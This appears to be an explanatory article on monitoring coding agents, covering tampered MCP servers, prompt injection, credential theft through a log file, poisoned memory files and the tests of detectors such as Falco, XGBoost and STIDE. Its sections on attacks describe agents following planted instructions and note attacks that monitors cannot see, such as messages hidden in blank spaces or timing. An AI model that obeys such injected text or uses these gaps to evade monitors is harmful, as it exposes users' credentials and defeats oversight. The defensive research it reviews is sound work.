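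The collection, called Agent Cross-Layer Evidence (ACE), covers 17 threat models. Most pair a route to the agent with an attacker's goal, such as a poisoned file that gets the agent to run a command. About half of the sessions use real MCP servers, 31 in all, and for the attacks the team altered the servers' code to imitate a compromised package. In the other half, the attack comes through a file, a web page, a retrieved document, the agent's memory file or the user's own prompt. The team also sorted the attacks into 12 mechanics by what a monitor could observe, so running an injected command counts as one mechanic however the instruction reached the agent.

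Each session ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, in its own container. The tracing tool strace recorded 15 kinds of system call. Half of the sessions lasted under nine seconds. The credentials were fake, and a machine in the laboratory answered all outgoing connections, so a `connect` to the attacker's address succeeded even though no data reached anyone. Network calls in a real theft may therefore look different.

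### How the team labelled a session

An attack may have no effect even after it is in place, because the agent may never use the altered tool or may refuse the planted instruction. In three of the 17 threat models, the agent refused every time. Each attack design therefore included a check for the attack's effect. A check on the system calls might require an `execve` of a shell or a `connect` to a particular address, and a check on the application evidence might look for a planted phrase in the agent's reply.

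| What happened in the session | Sessions | How the team scored it |
|---|---|---|
| No attack in place | 1,225 | Legitimate |
| Attack in place, and the check found its effect | 1,358 | Malicious |
| Attack in place, but the agent never used the altered tool or file | 1,002 | Legitimate |
| Attack of a kind that leaves no mark in either kind of evidence | 66 | Legitimate |
| Agent used the altered tool or file, but the check found no effect | 396 | Left out |

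Counting the 1,002 unused attacks as legitimate makes sense for a monitor of actions, because nothing harmful happened. But a company may also want to know whether it has installed a tampered tool, and these detectors are much worse at detecting that. When the team rescored seven of them, counting the unused attacks and the excluded sessions as malicious, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.18.

The labels could also favour the kernel evidence. Of the 141 attack designs, 70 are checked using only system calls, so a session with one of those attacks counts as malicious only if the attack's effect appears in the system-call trace. King and colleagues tested for this using only the 239 malicious sessions whose main effect appears in the application evidence, alone or alongside system calls. On attack families absent from training, kernel evidence still beat application evidence for all five of the language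 models and table-reading models tested this way, so the labels are unlikely to explain the whole advantage.

### Turning a session into 86 numbers

Four of the detectors read a session as a list of numbers, 57 from the system calls and 29 from the application evidence.

| Evidence | Features | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel: totals | 3 | All recorded calls; number of different calls used |
| Kernel: individual calls | 42 | The count, its logarithm and its share of the total, for each of 14 calls |
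| Kernel: pairs of calls | 8 | Writes relative to reads; programs started relative to processes created |
| Kernel: addresses and paths | 4 | Number of different outside addresses; number of different paths under `/tmp` |
| Application: user's prompt | 4 | Length; number of question marks |
| Application: list of tools | 10 | Length of the descriptions; how often they give orders |
| Application: tool calls and results | 13 | Number of calls; share that failed |
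| Application: new text in results | 2 | Words found in neither the prompt nor the tool descriptions |

For example, a session with 7 `execve` calls among 3,500 events would have a count of 7, a natural logarithm of 2.08 (taken of 7 + 1) and a share of 0.002. The logarithm keeps a few very large counts from dominating, and the share makes short and long sessions comparable.

None of the 57 kernel features records which file the agent opened or which address it contacted. Opening a private key adds one to the `openat` count, just as opening a source file does. The team left out these details so that an attacker couldn't escape detection by renaming files or moving to another server. But this also removes the clearest sign of credential theft, so a detector that checked for sensitive paths might well do better. The features also omit the order of the calls, which STIDE uses.

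The six language models in the test read text instead of numerical features. Their kernel evidence is a short summary with the count of each system call and the number of different paths. The summary also includes the actual addresses contacted and paths under `/tmp`, which the numerical features do not.

### Scores on attack families absent from training

A detector trained on an attack may recognise only that attack. To test for this, the team grouped the 12 mechanics into seven families, trained each detector on six and tested it on the seventh, repeating this for every family. They also held back from training the legitimate sessions that used the same servers or tools as the attacks in the test. The table gives the average AUROC over the seven tests for five of the ten detectors and for Falco, which the team added for comparison.

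| Detector | Application | Kernel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.703 | 0.750 | 0.850 |
| TabPFN | 0.633 | 0.777 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-235B, with 14 labelled examples | 0.705 | 0.775 | 0.829 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.722 | 0.882 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 0.688 | 0.922 | 0.791 |
| Falco's default rules | – | 0.572 | – |

XGBoost combines many small decision trees. TabPFN is already trained on other tables of data and uses the ACE training sessions as examples to compare with. The Qwen and Llama models are language models, and fine-tuning means training them further on labelled ACE sessions.

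For XGBoost, adding application evidence to kernel evidence raised the score by 0.10 (95 per cent interval 0.04 to 0.16). All ten detectors did better with both kinds of evidence than with application evidence alone. Compared with kernel evidence alone, four did clearly better with both, the fine-tuned Llama model did clearly worse, and the difference for the other five was uncertain. King and colleagues think the Llama model overfitted to details of the application text in its training sessions.

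The application evidence also lacked the user's first prompt in 1,176 sessions, so a detector couldn't compare the agent's actions with the request. When the team scored only the sessions that had the prompt, kernel evidence still beat application evidence for all six language models, so the missing prompts don't explain the gap.

All these scores are lower than those for familiar attacks. When every attack family was present in training, XGBoost scored 0.931 on kernel evidence and 0.988 on kernel and application evidence together. The fine-tuned Llama model seemed to generalize much better to unfamiliar attacks. Its score on kernel evidence fell only from 0.977 to 0.922, though a further test casts doubt on the 0.922.

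In that test, the team replaced most addresses and `/tmp` paths in the summaries with placeholders but kept the counts. The trained model's score dropped to 0.620. Some of the drop came from the unfamiliar format, so the team trained new models on the altered summaries. These scored 0.759, about the same as XGBoost using counts alone. Much of the original model's advantage therefore came from particular names and addresses. Some of these would also help against real attackers, since a monitor should treat an unknown server as suspicious. Others may reflect habits of the people who wrote the attacks, such as how they named temporary files. The score of 0.922 therefore describes performance on this collection, and a deployed detector could do considerably worse against other attackers.

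The team also tried detectors that read the system calls one by one. One learned from legitimate sessions to predict the next call and treated surprising calls as suspicious, an approach similar to STIDE's. It scored 0.517, barely above chance. Three other models that read individual events scored between 0.553 and 0.578, and the two that ignored the order did slightly better than the one that used it. A fourth model, which read the short summary, scored 0.836. The comparison is imperfect because the summary presents addresses and paths in a much more convenient form. But it supports the argument that an agent has no stable order of calls to learn, even in sessions that last a few seconds.

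### Why Falco's default rules could not separate the sessions

When any match counted as an alert, the rules flagged every session in ACE, so the true-positive and false-positive rates were both 100 per cent. To calculate an AUROC, the team scored each session by the number of different rules that fired, which gave the 0.572 in the table.

The appendix gives firing rates for five of the rules.

| Rule | Legitimate sessions | Malicious sessions |
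|---|---|---|
| An untrusted program reads a sensitive file | 100% | 100% |
| A program creates a hidden file | 99.9% | 100% |
| An untrusted program starts a shell | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| Connection to a non-standard port | 4.6% | 13.4% |
| Connection to an address range reserved for documentation | 0% | 2.7% |

Claude Code triggers the first three rules during normal work. It starts bash to run commands, writes hidden temporary files, and opens `/etc/passwd` and similar files while loading libraries. These events occur with or without an attack, so counting them adds the same amount to almost every score.

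The last two rules help a little in distinguishing attacks from other sessions, but neither catches many attacks. The documentation rule would be useless outside the laboratory. It fires because the researchers used addresses reserved for documentation in place of attackers' servers, and a real attacker can't receive data at those addresses.

These figures may not describe a standard Falco installation. The team rewrote the rules to work on strace records and describes a default file of about 100 rules. But according to Falco's *Default Rules*, only the stable rules load by default. None of the 25 stable rules that Falco lists is a general rule about hidden files or documentation addresses, and the only one about non-standard ports applies to SSH.

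The two remaining rules also appear broader than the originals. Falco's original shell rule applies only to listed parent programs, and its list of sensitive files includes `/etc/shadow` but not `/etc/passwd`. An unmodified Falco installation might therefore raise far fewer alerts on these sessions. It might also miss most of the attacks, since few of its stable rules concern the files and tools coding agents use. The experiment shows that rules against shells and hidden files fail on agents, consistent with Sysdig's experience, but the error rates of a standard installation remain unknown.

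### Which attacks leave a kernel trace

The next table breaks the results down by attack, with each score averaged over the ten detectors. Unlike in the held-out tests, the detectors had trained on the same kind of attack, because some kinds had too few sessions to hold out separately. The scores are therefore useful for comparing types of evidence, but they overstate how well the detectors would perform on new attacks.

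| Attack | Malicious sessions | Application | Kernel | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected shell command | 264 | .812 | .846 | .915 |
| Credential reading | 227 | .876 | .882 | .978 |
| Theft through a log file | 244 | .586 | .976 | .970 |
| Resource exhaustion | 109 | .915 | .939 | .973 |
| Audit-log poisoning | 11 | .608 | .932 | .954 |
| Altered tool schema | 85 | .672 | .844 | .867 |
| Instructions in tool descriptions | 113 | .783 | .756 | .902 |
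| Injection through retrieved references | 53 | .906 | .703 | .927 |
| Planted instruction to write output | 162 | .967 | .962 | .970 |
| Theft by network redirection | 37 | .791 | .794 | .871 |
| Preference manipulation | 29 | .687 | .701 | .834 |
| Multi-stage persistence | 24 | .883 | .867 | .982 |

In the theft through a log file, a tampered tool does what the user asked and also copies a credential into a log. This invented trace of such a tool leaves out the libraries:

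```
1 [601] openat(AT_FDCWD, "/home/dev/notes.md", O_RDONLY)            = 5
2 [601] read(5, "Meeting on Tuesday"..., 8192)                      = 640
3 [601] openat(AT_FDCWD, "/credentials", O_RDONLY)                  = 6
4 [601] read(6, <secret>, 8192)                                     = 412
5 [601] openat(AT_FDCWD, "/tmp/.tool.log", O_WRONLY|O_CREAT, 0600)  = 7
6 [601] write(7, <secret>, 412)                                     = 412
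7 [601] write(1, "Meeting on Tuesday"..., 640)                      = 640
```

The conversation contains only the request for the notes and the text that the tool returned in line 7. The tool's own code performed lines 3 to 6, so the model never learned of them and couldn't have reported them. This explains why application evidence scored .586, close to chance. The kernel evidence includes the additional reads and writes and often an additional path under `/tmp`. (The secret is still on the machine at line 7. The attacker needs another step to collect it.)

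Reading the tool list before the session wouldn't help much either. Of the 82 malicious MCP server designs, 52 left the list unchanged. A Cisco scanner that searches such lists for suspicious phrases caught 15.9 per cent of the MCP attacks and wrongly flagged 16.3 per cent of the other sessions, so it did no better than guessing.

Application evidence was better than kernel evidence at detecting injection through retrieved references, scoring .906 against .703. In this attack, planted text in a document the agent looks up changes what the agent tells the user. A detector with the conversation can read the changed answer, but the agent can open the document and reply with the same system calls as in a legitimate session. The kernel score was still above chance, so something in these sessions did differ. Perhaps the planted text led the agent to take extra steps, but with only 53 malicious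 sessions it is hard to tell.

Credential reading falls between these cases, with .876 on application evidence, .882 on kernel evidence and .978 on both. This is probably because the collection includes two forms of the attack. In one, the agent follows a planted instruction and may open the credential file with its own file-reading tool, in which case the conversation records the path. In the other, a tampered MCP server opens the file in its own code, as in line 3 of the trace, and only the system calls record it. The application evidence also helps because the kernel features leave out the path, and one extra `openat` call is hard to notice in a typical session with over 600 of them.

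The altered tool schema is a less obvious case, in which the attacker changes the description of a tool's inputs, for example by adding a field. The application evidence includes this change, yet detection from that evidence scored only .672. The team's own check could compare the description with the original, but a detector has only the altered copy, in which the extra field may not look unusual. The system calls helped, perhaps because the altered server behaved differently when it ran.

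Preference manipulation, which steers the agent's choices, was hard to detect from kernel or application evidence alone. An agent that picks the attacker's preferred option still performs a plausible action, so both its words and its system calls can look normal. Combining the two kinds of evidence raised the score to .834.

Adding kernel evidence to application evidence improved the average score for each of the 12 attacks. The gain was smallest for planted instructions to write output (.003) and largest for theft through a log file (.384). Some individual scores are rough, particularly those for audit-log poisoning, which are based on 11 malicious sessions.

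The team also built attacks, not on this list, that neither kind of evidence can reveal. In these, a tool returns false content, hides a message in blank spaces or signals through the timing of its calls. For instance, a tool makes the same system calls whether the answer it returns is true or false.

### Typical sessions look alike

For most attacks, no single count is enough to identify the session as malicious. The table compares the 1,225 legitimate sessions with the 1,358 malicious ones. Only 10% of sessions exceed the 90th percentile, and only 1% exceed the 99th.

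| Count per session | Median: legitimate / malicious | 90th percentile: legitimate / malicious | 99th percentile: legitimate / malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| `execve` | 7 / 7 | 24 / 26 | 63 / 23,453 |
| `connect` | 29 / 31 | 51 / 67 | 259 / 93,907 |
| `openat` | 633 / 674 | 1,832 / 2,482 | 7,652 / 235,186 |
| Different outside addresses | 11 / 11 | 13 / 20 | 40 / 41 |
| Different paths under `/tmp` | 1 / 2 | 10 / 10 | 37 / 29,961 |

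A typical malicious session starts as many programs and contacts as many addresses as a legitimate one. This strengthens the experiment, because the detectors couldn't succeed merely by flagging busy sessions. It also means an operator can't catch most of these attacks with a simple limit, such as an alarm at 50 program starts.

The very large values at the 99th percentile probably come from resource-exhaustion attacks, in which the agent runs a command or fetches pages in a loop. These attacks make up 8 per cent of the malicious sessions. A limit on program starts would easily catch such loops but would miss a theft that takes four extra calls.

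King and colleagues conclude that the groups differ almost entirely in these upper tails. That is true of each count by itself, but it can't fully explain the detectors' scores. If one count perfectly identified a tenth of the malicious sessions and did no better than chance on the rest, the AUROC would be 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55, far below the 0.750 that XGBoost reached on unfamiliar attacks. The detector must therefore combine several features, for instance a normal number of reads with an unusually high number of writes.

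These features are totals for a whole session, so the detectors can classify a session only after it has ended and, like AgentSight, can't stop a theft. The short sessions also make detection easier than it would be in ordinary use, because four extra calls are a larger share of a nine-second session than of an afternoon's work. King and colleagues didn't test sessions as long as an afternoon.

### Detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate

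A detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alerts. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 that raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2 per cent of sessions were attacks. That detector scores records of tool calls, but the same problem applies to detectors that score system calls.

King and colleagues give no detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate for attack families absent from training. Their appendices give such rates for the MCP sessions, but the detectors had trained on, or had examples of, every attack family. The test has 731 malicious sessions and 1,140 others.

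| Detector | Evidence | Attacks caught at up to 1% false positives | At up to 5% | At up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Both | 86.2% | 93.6% | 97.0% |
| TabPFN | Both | 85.6% | 92.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Kernel | 82.2% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-80B, with 14 labelled examples | Both | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.3% |

The results for the first three detectors are strong but probably optimistic. The attacks were of familiar kinds, and the team chose each threshold using the same sessions it then scored. An operator has to choose the threshold beforehand, without knowing which sessions will be attacks. The 1 per cent column is also based on about ten false alarms, so a few more or fewer would change it noticeably.

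The Qwen model detects almost nothing at the stricter false-positive limits because it uses only a few round numbers as confidence scores. Many sessions share the same score, so a threshold must flag all of them or none. At the next available threshold, the false-positive rate jumps to 7.3 per cent. A language model used as a judge may therefore have a respectable AUROC but no usable threshold for an operator who can tolerate few false alarms.

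### Transfer to another agent

To test whether the detectors had merely learned patterns specific to Claude Code, the team recorded 592 sessions with a different agent, which ran Mistral's Devstral 2 model in a small Python program the team wrote. The team trained each detector only on ACE sessions with the same family of attack it was tested on, so the test changed the agent but not the type of attack. The scores are averages over five attack families.

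| Detector | Evidence | AUROC on the new agent | Credential theft only |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Both | 0.842 | 0.718 |
| TabPFN | Both | 0.662 | 0.418 |
| Qwen3-80B, with two labelled examples | Both | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | Kernel | 0.849 | 0.605 |

The team traced TabPFN's low score to a single feature, the number of different paths under `/tmp`. Claude Code keeps temporary files there, so the count was above zero in every ACE session. The new agent keeps tool results in memory, and its count was zero in 57 per cent of sessions. TabPFN's training data contained no zeros for this feature, and the model gave them far too much weight. XGBoost can leave a feature out of its decisions, which made it less vulnerable.

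An update to Claude Code that moved its temporary files could cause the same failure without a change of agent. An operator would therefore need to retest such a detector after each update, or at least watch for features whose normal values have shifted.

The near-perfect Qwen result deserves some caution because the new collection has only 13 attack designs and seven kinds of legitimate task, some of which, such as simple arithmetic and looking up a document, are easy to tell from an attack. All four detectors scored lowest on credential theft, where the scores for TabPFN and the Llama model were close to or below the 0.5 expected from chance.

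## Attacks on an agent's own memory and settings files

Many agents keep files that shape their later work, such as notes from past sessions, standing instructions and settings. If text planted in a web page or document leads an agent to change one of these files, the change can affect every later session, even after the page or document is gone.

*Taming OpenClaw* (2026) demonstrates an attack on the memory of OpenClaw, an agent that runs on its user's own machine. A planted instruction got the agent to add a made-up rule to `MEMORY.md`, the file that holds its lasting notes. The instruction looked like a routine memory update and contained no openly harmful command. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), a similar attack got its instructions into memory 73.7 per cent of the time on OpenClaw and 66.9 per cent on Claude Code. A defence in the agent's prompt reduced these rates substantially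 but gave little protection once the instructions were stored.

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent's memory and settings files its "self-state" and tests how well an operating system can protect them.

| Part of the self-state | What it holds | Examples in OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Facts and notes kept between sessions | `MEMORY.md`, a log for each day |
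| Instructions | The agent's identity and rules, and what it assumes about the user | `SOUL.md`, `AGENTS.md`, `USER.md` |
| Configuration | Settings and recurring actions | `openclaw.json`, `HEARTBEAT.md` |

In the study's threat model, the attacker has no access to the machine and can only plant text where the agent will read it. The study assumes that this text hijacks the agent, and examines what the agent can then do to its own files. The monitor and the backups belong to a separate account, and the agent can't write to them.

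Sysdig's rule against outside access to an agent's configuration doesn't help here, because the agent makes the change itself.

### When an attack and an update look the same

In the invented trace below, an agent adds two notes to its daily log. The user asked for the first, and a web page planted the second.

```
1 [701] openat(AT_FDCWD, "memory/2026-07-14.md", O_WRONLY|O_APPEND) = 8
2 [701] write(8, <note the user asked for>, 64)                     = 64
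3 [701] openat(AT_FDCWD, "memory/2026-07-14.md", O_WRONLY|O_APPEND) = 8
4 [701] write(8, <false note from a web page>, 64)                  = 64
```

The process, path, calls and number of bytes are the same. Only the text differs, and many monitors don't record it.

Chen and colleagues express this as an overlap condition. Let R be one of the agent's files, L(R) the legitimate operations on it and A(R) the operations an attacker induces. Let π(x) be everything a given detector receives about operation x. An attack a overlaps with a legitimate update ℓ when

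π(a) = π(ℓ), for some a in A(R) and ℓ in L(R)

A detector that uses only this input is a function D from inputs to verdicts. If π(a) = π(ℓ), then D(π(a)) = D(π(ℓ)), so the detector flags both operations or neither. More training data or a better model can't change that. A randomized detector would still flag each operation with the same probability.

The condition doesn't cover every attack on these files. For example, if an agent never deletes `MEMORY.md` in normal work, an attacker's deletion of it doesn't match any legitimate operation. The first version of the paper defined self-state attacks so that every attack operation also had to be a possible legitimate one. The revised version drops this requirement and applies the argument only to attacks that match at least one legitimate update.

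The result also depends on the detector's input. STIDE, for example, uses the surrounding calls too, so it might distinguish two identical writes if they come from different sequences, but this would need to be tested. A monitor that recorded the text in lines 2 and 4 would receive different inputs, but it would then have to determine whether a plausible English sentence belonged in the log.

The first version of the paper argues that the operating system can detect the attack only when the false note is written, because the note later takes effect inside the model's reasoning. This seems too strong, since the monitor can still record the theft if the note leads the agent to send out a private key a week later. The paper's appendix suggests looking for such later changes in file access and network connections. But a false note may instead lead only to bad advice or a wrongly approved payment,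 which could produce ordinary system calls.

### Four workloads and a catalogue of attacks

The attack catalogue combines the three parts of the self-state with four ways to corrupt a file: changing its contents, adding to them, deleting the file, or altering its permissions so that the agent can't read it. The changes range in size from a whole file to four bytes or fewer. Excluding combinations that make little sense, such as adding text to a settings file that would then fail to load, leaves 23 kinds of attack.

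A small change to an agent's memory or settings files can matter as much as a large one. For example, changing a spending limit in the agent's notes from 100 to 900 alters one character and leaves the file's size the same.

The legitimate activity came from four workloads: coding, research, operations and general assistance. In the first version, the coding tasks were programming exercises and the research tasks were questions about Wikipedia articles. In the operations tasks, the agent changed its own settings, for instance by registering a new tool. The general tasks included drafting emails and sorting files.

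For the revised paper, the team trained detectors on 176 clean runs and tested them on 60 more, along with 55 attack runs. A language model drove 35 of the attack runs. The detectors were:

- AIDE, which compares files with a stored record of their earlier state
- Falco, with its rules on system calls
- STIDE, with sequences of six calls
- UNICORN, which looks for anomalies in provenance, the record of which process created, read or changed which object
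- statistical baselines of the agent's file changes
- small supervised models, which learn from labelled examples.

Every detector with broad coverage of the attack catalogue also flagged a substantial part of the legitimate activity, and the more selective detectors covered only part of the catalogue. The test included only 60 clean runs, which is too few to confirm a very low false-positive rate.

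The first version of the paper used simpler detectors, and its figures show in detail how the trade-off arises.

### Scoring a single write

The statistical baseline in that version judges each change by its size and by the time since the last change of the same type to the same file. For each file and type of operation, it learns the mean μ and standard deviation σ of past size changes and of the logarithms of past waiting times. The score of a new change is the larger of two distances:

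score = max( |size change − μ_size| / σ_size , |log(wait) − μ_wait| / σ_wait )

A change raises an alarm if it scores 2 or more, which means its size or timing is at least two standard deviations from normal.

Suppose an operations agent's past additions to its daily log average 120 bytes, with a standard deviation of 60. The natural logarithm of the time between additions, in seconds, averages 5.0 (about two and a half minutes), with a standard deviation of 1.2. A planted instruction then makes the agent add a false note of 190 bytes, 400 seconds after the previous addition.

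- Size: (190 − 120) / 60 = 1.17
- Wait: (5.99 − 5.0) / 1.2 = 0.83

The detector scores notes by their size and ignores their content, so the false note scores 1.17 and raises no alarm. If the agent later adds an accurate 300-byte account of a system failure, that note scores (300 − 120) / 60 = 3.0 and raises a false alarm.

Files that the agent rarely changes cause a different problem. If the baseline contains only one past addition, of 100 bytes, the standard deviation is zero. The detector then uses its minimum instead, which is 10 per cent of the mean (10 bytes), and ignores the timing. An ordinary addition of 125 bytes therefore scores 2.5 and raises an alarm. If the detector has never recorded that type of change to the file, the score is infinite.

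### Attacks caught and legitimate changes flagged

The team compared two forms of this baseline with a file-integrity check modelled on the security monitor Wazuh. The check raises an alarm whenever a file's size, permissions or contents change. The team trained the pooled baseline on all four workloads and each separate baseline on just one.

The team applied the 23 kinds of attack to different files, which gave 43 variants. It built each variant as a record of one file event and inserted it at a random point in a real legitimate session, repeating this 30 times per workload. The false-positive rates are shares of file events, not of sessions.

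| Detector | Attacks caught | False positives: coding | Research | Operations | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-integrity check | All 43 variants in every trial | 77% | 76% | 99% | 87% |
| Pooled baseline | 13 of 23 kinds reliably | 0% | 14% | 8% | 0% |
| Separate baselines | 11 of 23 kinds reliably | 36% | 33% | 8% | 18% |

("Reliably" means in at least 80 per cent of trials on every workload.)

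The file-integrity check works well for files that should never change, such as a server's programs. An agent's memory changes all the time, so most of the check's alerts come from the agent's normal work. Its perfect true-positive rate means little, because every attack in this catalogue changes something it monitors.

With separate baselines, the detector reliably caught deletion of the main memory file and replacement of its whole contents. It also caught most changes to the agent's identity and rules, because the agent hardly ever edited those files in the legitimate sessions. Detection rates for another eight kinds of attack were between 50 and 80 per cent on their worst workload. The remaining four, all small changes to memory, had detection rates below 50 per cent on at least one workload.

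| Change to memory | Caught: coding | Research | Operations | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting about a line | 70% | 80% | 42% | 53% |
| Changing four bytes or fewer | 63% | 60% | 27% | 58% |
| Adding about a line | 82% | 100% | 37% | 60% |
| Adding four bytes or fewer | 65% | 58% | 48% | 23% |

The operations agent wrote to its memory often and in varied amounts, so small malicious changes were usually within its normal range. The detector still did better than chance on this agent, catching 27 per cent of the smallest edits while flagging 8 per cent of legitimate events. Its detection rates were higher for the coding agent, but it also flagged 36 per cent of that agent's legitimate events.

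An attacker gains a little by timing the attack. Detection of one large change to the operations agent's memory fell from 77 to 47 per cent when the attack ran during the agent's busiest periods. Across the catalogue, however, changing the timing moved only two of the 23 kinds of attack to a different detection band. The test did not include slow poisoning through many small writes, each of which would look normal by itself.

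### Separate baselines for each workload

Separate baselines should help if agents' workloads differ, since changing the settings file is routine for an operations agent but odd for a coding agent. They did improve detection of small changes to the settings, because the pooled baseline included the operations agent's many edits and so treated such changes as normal for all agents. Separate baselines raised the detection rate for the four hardest-to-catch kinds of attack by an average of 46 percentage points.

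Separate baselines caught more attacks, but they also raised the false-positive rate on three of the four workloads. A lower threshold would have much the same effect. Chen and colleagues regard the pooled baseline's low false-positive rates as misleading, because the operations agent supplied most of the data and made the detector too tolerant of the other agents. That explains the low rates, but an analyst using the pooled baseline would still have received fewer false alarms. The revised paper also found only a modest improvement from separate baselines.

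The false-positive rates for three of the workloads are very uncertain because the agents produced few events on their own files. Each workload consisted of 150 task runs (30 tasks in five orders), but the coding agent produced only 29 such events across all its runs, the research agent 42 and the general assistant 98. The coding agent's rate of 36 per cent comes from about ten test events per trial and has a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. The operations agent produced 1,677 events, so its rate of 8 per cent is much more certain. More training data might well reduce the other rates.

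The baselines also reflect how the team set up its agents. The coding agent had instructions not to write to `MEMORY.md` during normal tasks, while the research agent's instructions made writing to memory its main output. Even so, the operations agent wrote to memory more often than the research agent, so an operator could easily misjudge an agent's normal behaviour by guessing from its job description.

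The test agent was a simplified version of OpenClaw, about 2,000 lines of Python, and ran on a single model, Gemini 3 Flash. It had no plug-ins or connections to messaging services, which would add more file activity in a full installation. The team also wrote the operations and general tasks itself. The results are good evidence that small memory edits can look like normal ones, but the exact rates may not hold for other agents. The team expects that some attacks it caught reliably would be harder to detect if an agent regularly edits its own rules.

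### Locking the files

An operator could avoid the detection problem by making the files read-only. The first version of the paper simulated this by replaying the recorded sessions under increasingly strict file permissions.

| Files locked | Kinds of attack blocked | Legitimate changes allowed: coding | Research | Operations | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 23 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
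| Identity, persona and user description | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| All instructions | 9 | 100% | 100% | 61% | 92% |
| Instructions and configuration | 14 | 100% | 100% | 11% | 69% |
| The same, plus `MEMORY.md` | 16 | 93% | 90% | 9% | 31% |
| All self-state, including daily logs | 23 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Locking the instruction and configuration files stopped 14 kinds of attack on the coding and research agents and blocked no legitimate changes. The operations agent could hardly work under the same policy because its job was to change settings. None of the agents could update their memory when every file was locked.

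The table probably overstates the protection. The simulation checked permissions on the target file, but Linux uses the permissions on the containing folder to determine whether a program may delete or replace a file. An attacker can therefore still delete or replace a read-only file in a writable folder. The revised paper reports this problem in some of the tested controls. The controls that covered every tested operation also blocked the corresponding legitimate updates.

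### Protected backups as a fallback

If neither locking nor detection is enough, the owner can restore an earlier copy of the files. In the first version's test, restoring from a backup repaired the damage in all 640 trials where the backups survived. In another 80 trials, the attack deleted both the memory file and the backups, and recovery failed every time. In the revised version's test, the backups were kept where the agent's account could not destroy them. They survived such attacks, and restoring from them repaired every corruption tested.

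These tests assumed that someone had noticed the attack and knew which copy to restore. A false note may sit in memory for weeks before it affects anything, and by then the recent backups contain it too. An older copy may be clean but lack weeks of useful notes. The agent may also have turned the false note into a new rule or setting, so restoring the memory file alone would not undo all the damage.

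Restoring a backup also discards legitimate changes made since. The operations agent lost an average of 4 events with a backup every 5 events, and 35 with a backup every 60.

Newer systems make such backups faster and more consistent. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents store and manage their state, describes two of them. DeltaBox saves and restores an agent's whole sandbox within milliseconds. CRAB uses eBPF to classify the operating-system effects of each turn of the agent's work, so that saved copies line up with the ends of turns. CRAB raised the share of correct recoveries, meaning those in which the restored files and processes are consistent with each other, from 8 to 100 per cent. The owner must still work out which copy predates the attack.

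### Context the operating system lacks

Chen and colleagues conclude that the operating system can observe these attacks well enough. It can record each change, trace it to the process that made it, block it and restore the file afterwards. But it lacks the context to decide whether a particular change should stand. For the two log entries in the trace, the missing context is that the user asked for the first note and a web page led to the second.

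They call for defences designed around the agent's self-state, which would add such context to the decision and keep protected recovery points. The first version of their paper also suggests three checks: comparing the agent's files for consistency, examining a file again when the agent next reads it, and holding back a change until something has reviewed it. The experiments did not include any of these.

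A monitor could not always tell a false note from a useful one by knowing where it came from. A research agent reads web pages and writes down what it finds, so both kinds of note can come from the web. A monitor that held back every note based on outside text would stop much of the agent's work.

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), a study of attacks that spread between agents, proposes storing an agent's core instructions and security settings so that they can change only through a trusted channel outside the running agent, such as an update signed by an administrator. The agent then has no legitimate reason to write to those files (L(R) is empty in the overlap condition), so a control can refuse all its writes to them without blocking legitimate work. The operations agent in the experiment would need a different way to change its settings.

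The design divides memory into two stores. Summaries, tool results and outside content go into a store of candidate notes, and the software moves a note into trusted memory only if it meets a fixed policy. The model can propose notes but cannot approve them, so a monitor could treat any direct write by the agent to trusted memory as an attack. The difficulty is then in writing a policy that separates false notes from true ones. A policy that accepts only certain types of note, such as a preferred file format, could exclude many harmful instructions, but a false fact of an accepted type could still get through.

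## How many false alarms a monitoring team would face

Even a detector with a low false-positive rate can raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99 per cent of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 per cent chance of being ill, because there are so many more healthy people that their wrong results far outnumber the correct results among the sick. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging a positive result without considering how rare the disease is.

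The same calculation applies to agent sessions. Let p be the share of sessions that contain an attack, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. The probability that an alert is real is then

(p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions a day, one of them malicious. Its detector has a true-positive rate of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, roughly what XGBoost achieved on familiar attacks in the experiment by King and colleagues. The probability is

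(0.0001 × 0.9) / (0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.9999 × 0.01) = 0.0089

The detector raises about 100 false alarms a day and catches the daily attack on nine days out of ten, so under 1 per cent of its alerts are real. If an analyst spends ten minutes on each false alarm, checking them all takes nearly 17 hours a day, about the working time of two people.

For half the alerts to be real, the detector could raise an average of only 0.9 false alarms a day, equal to the number of attacks it catches. With 9,999 legitimate sessions a day, that is a false-positive rate of 0.009 per cent, or one false alarm in about 11,000 sessions.

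| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 8.3% |
| 0.009% | 0.9 | 50% |

At a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, catching every attack would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 0.89 to 0.99 per cent. That share depends much more on the assumed number of attacks. With ten malicious sessions a day instead of one, it would rise from 0.89 to 8.3 per cent.

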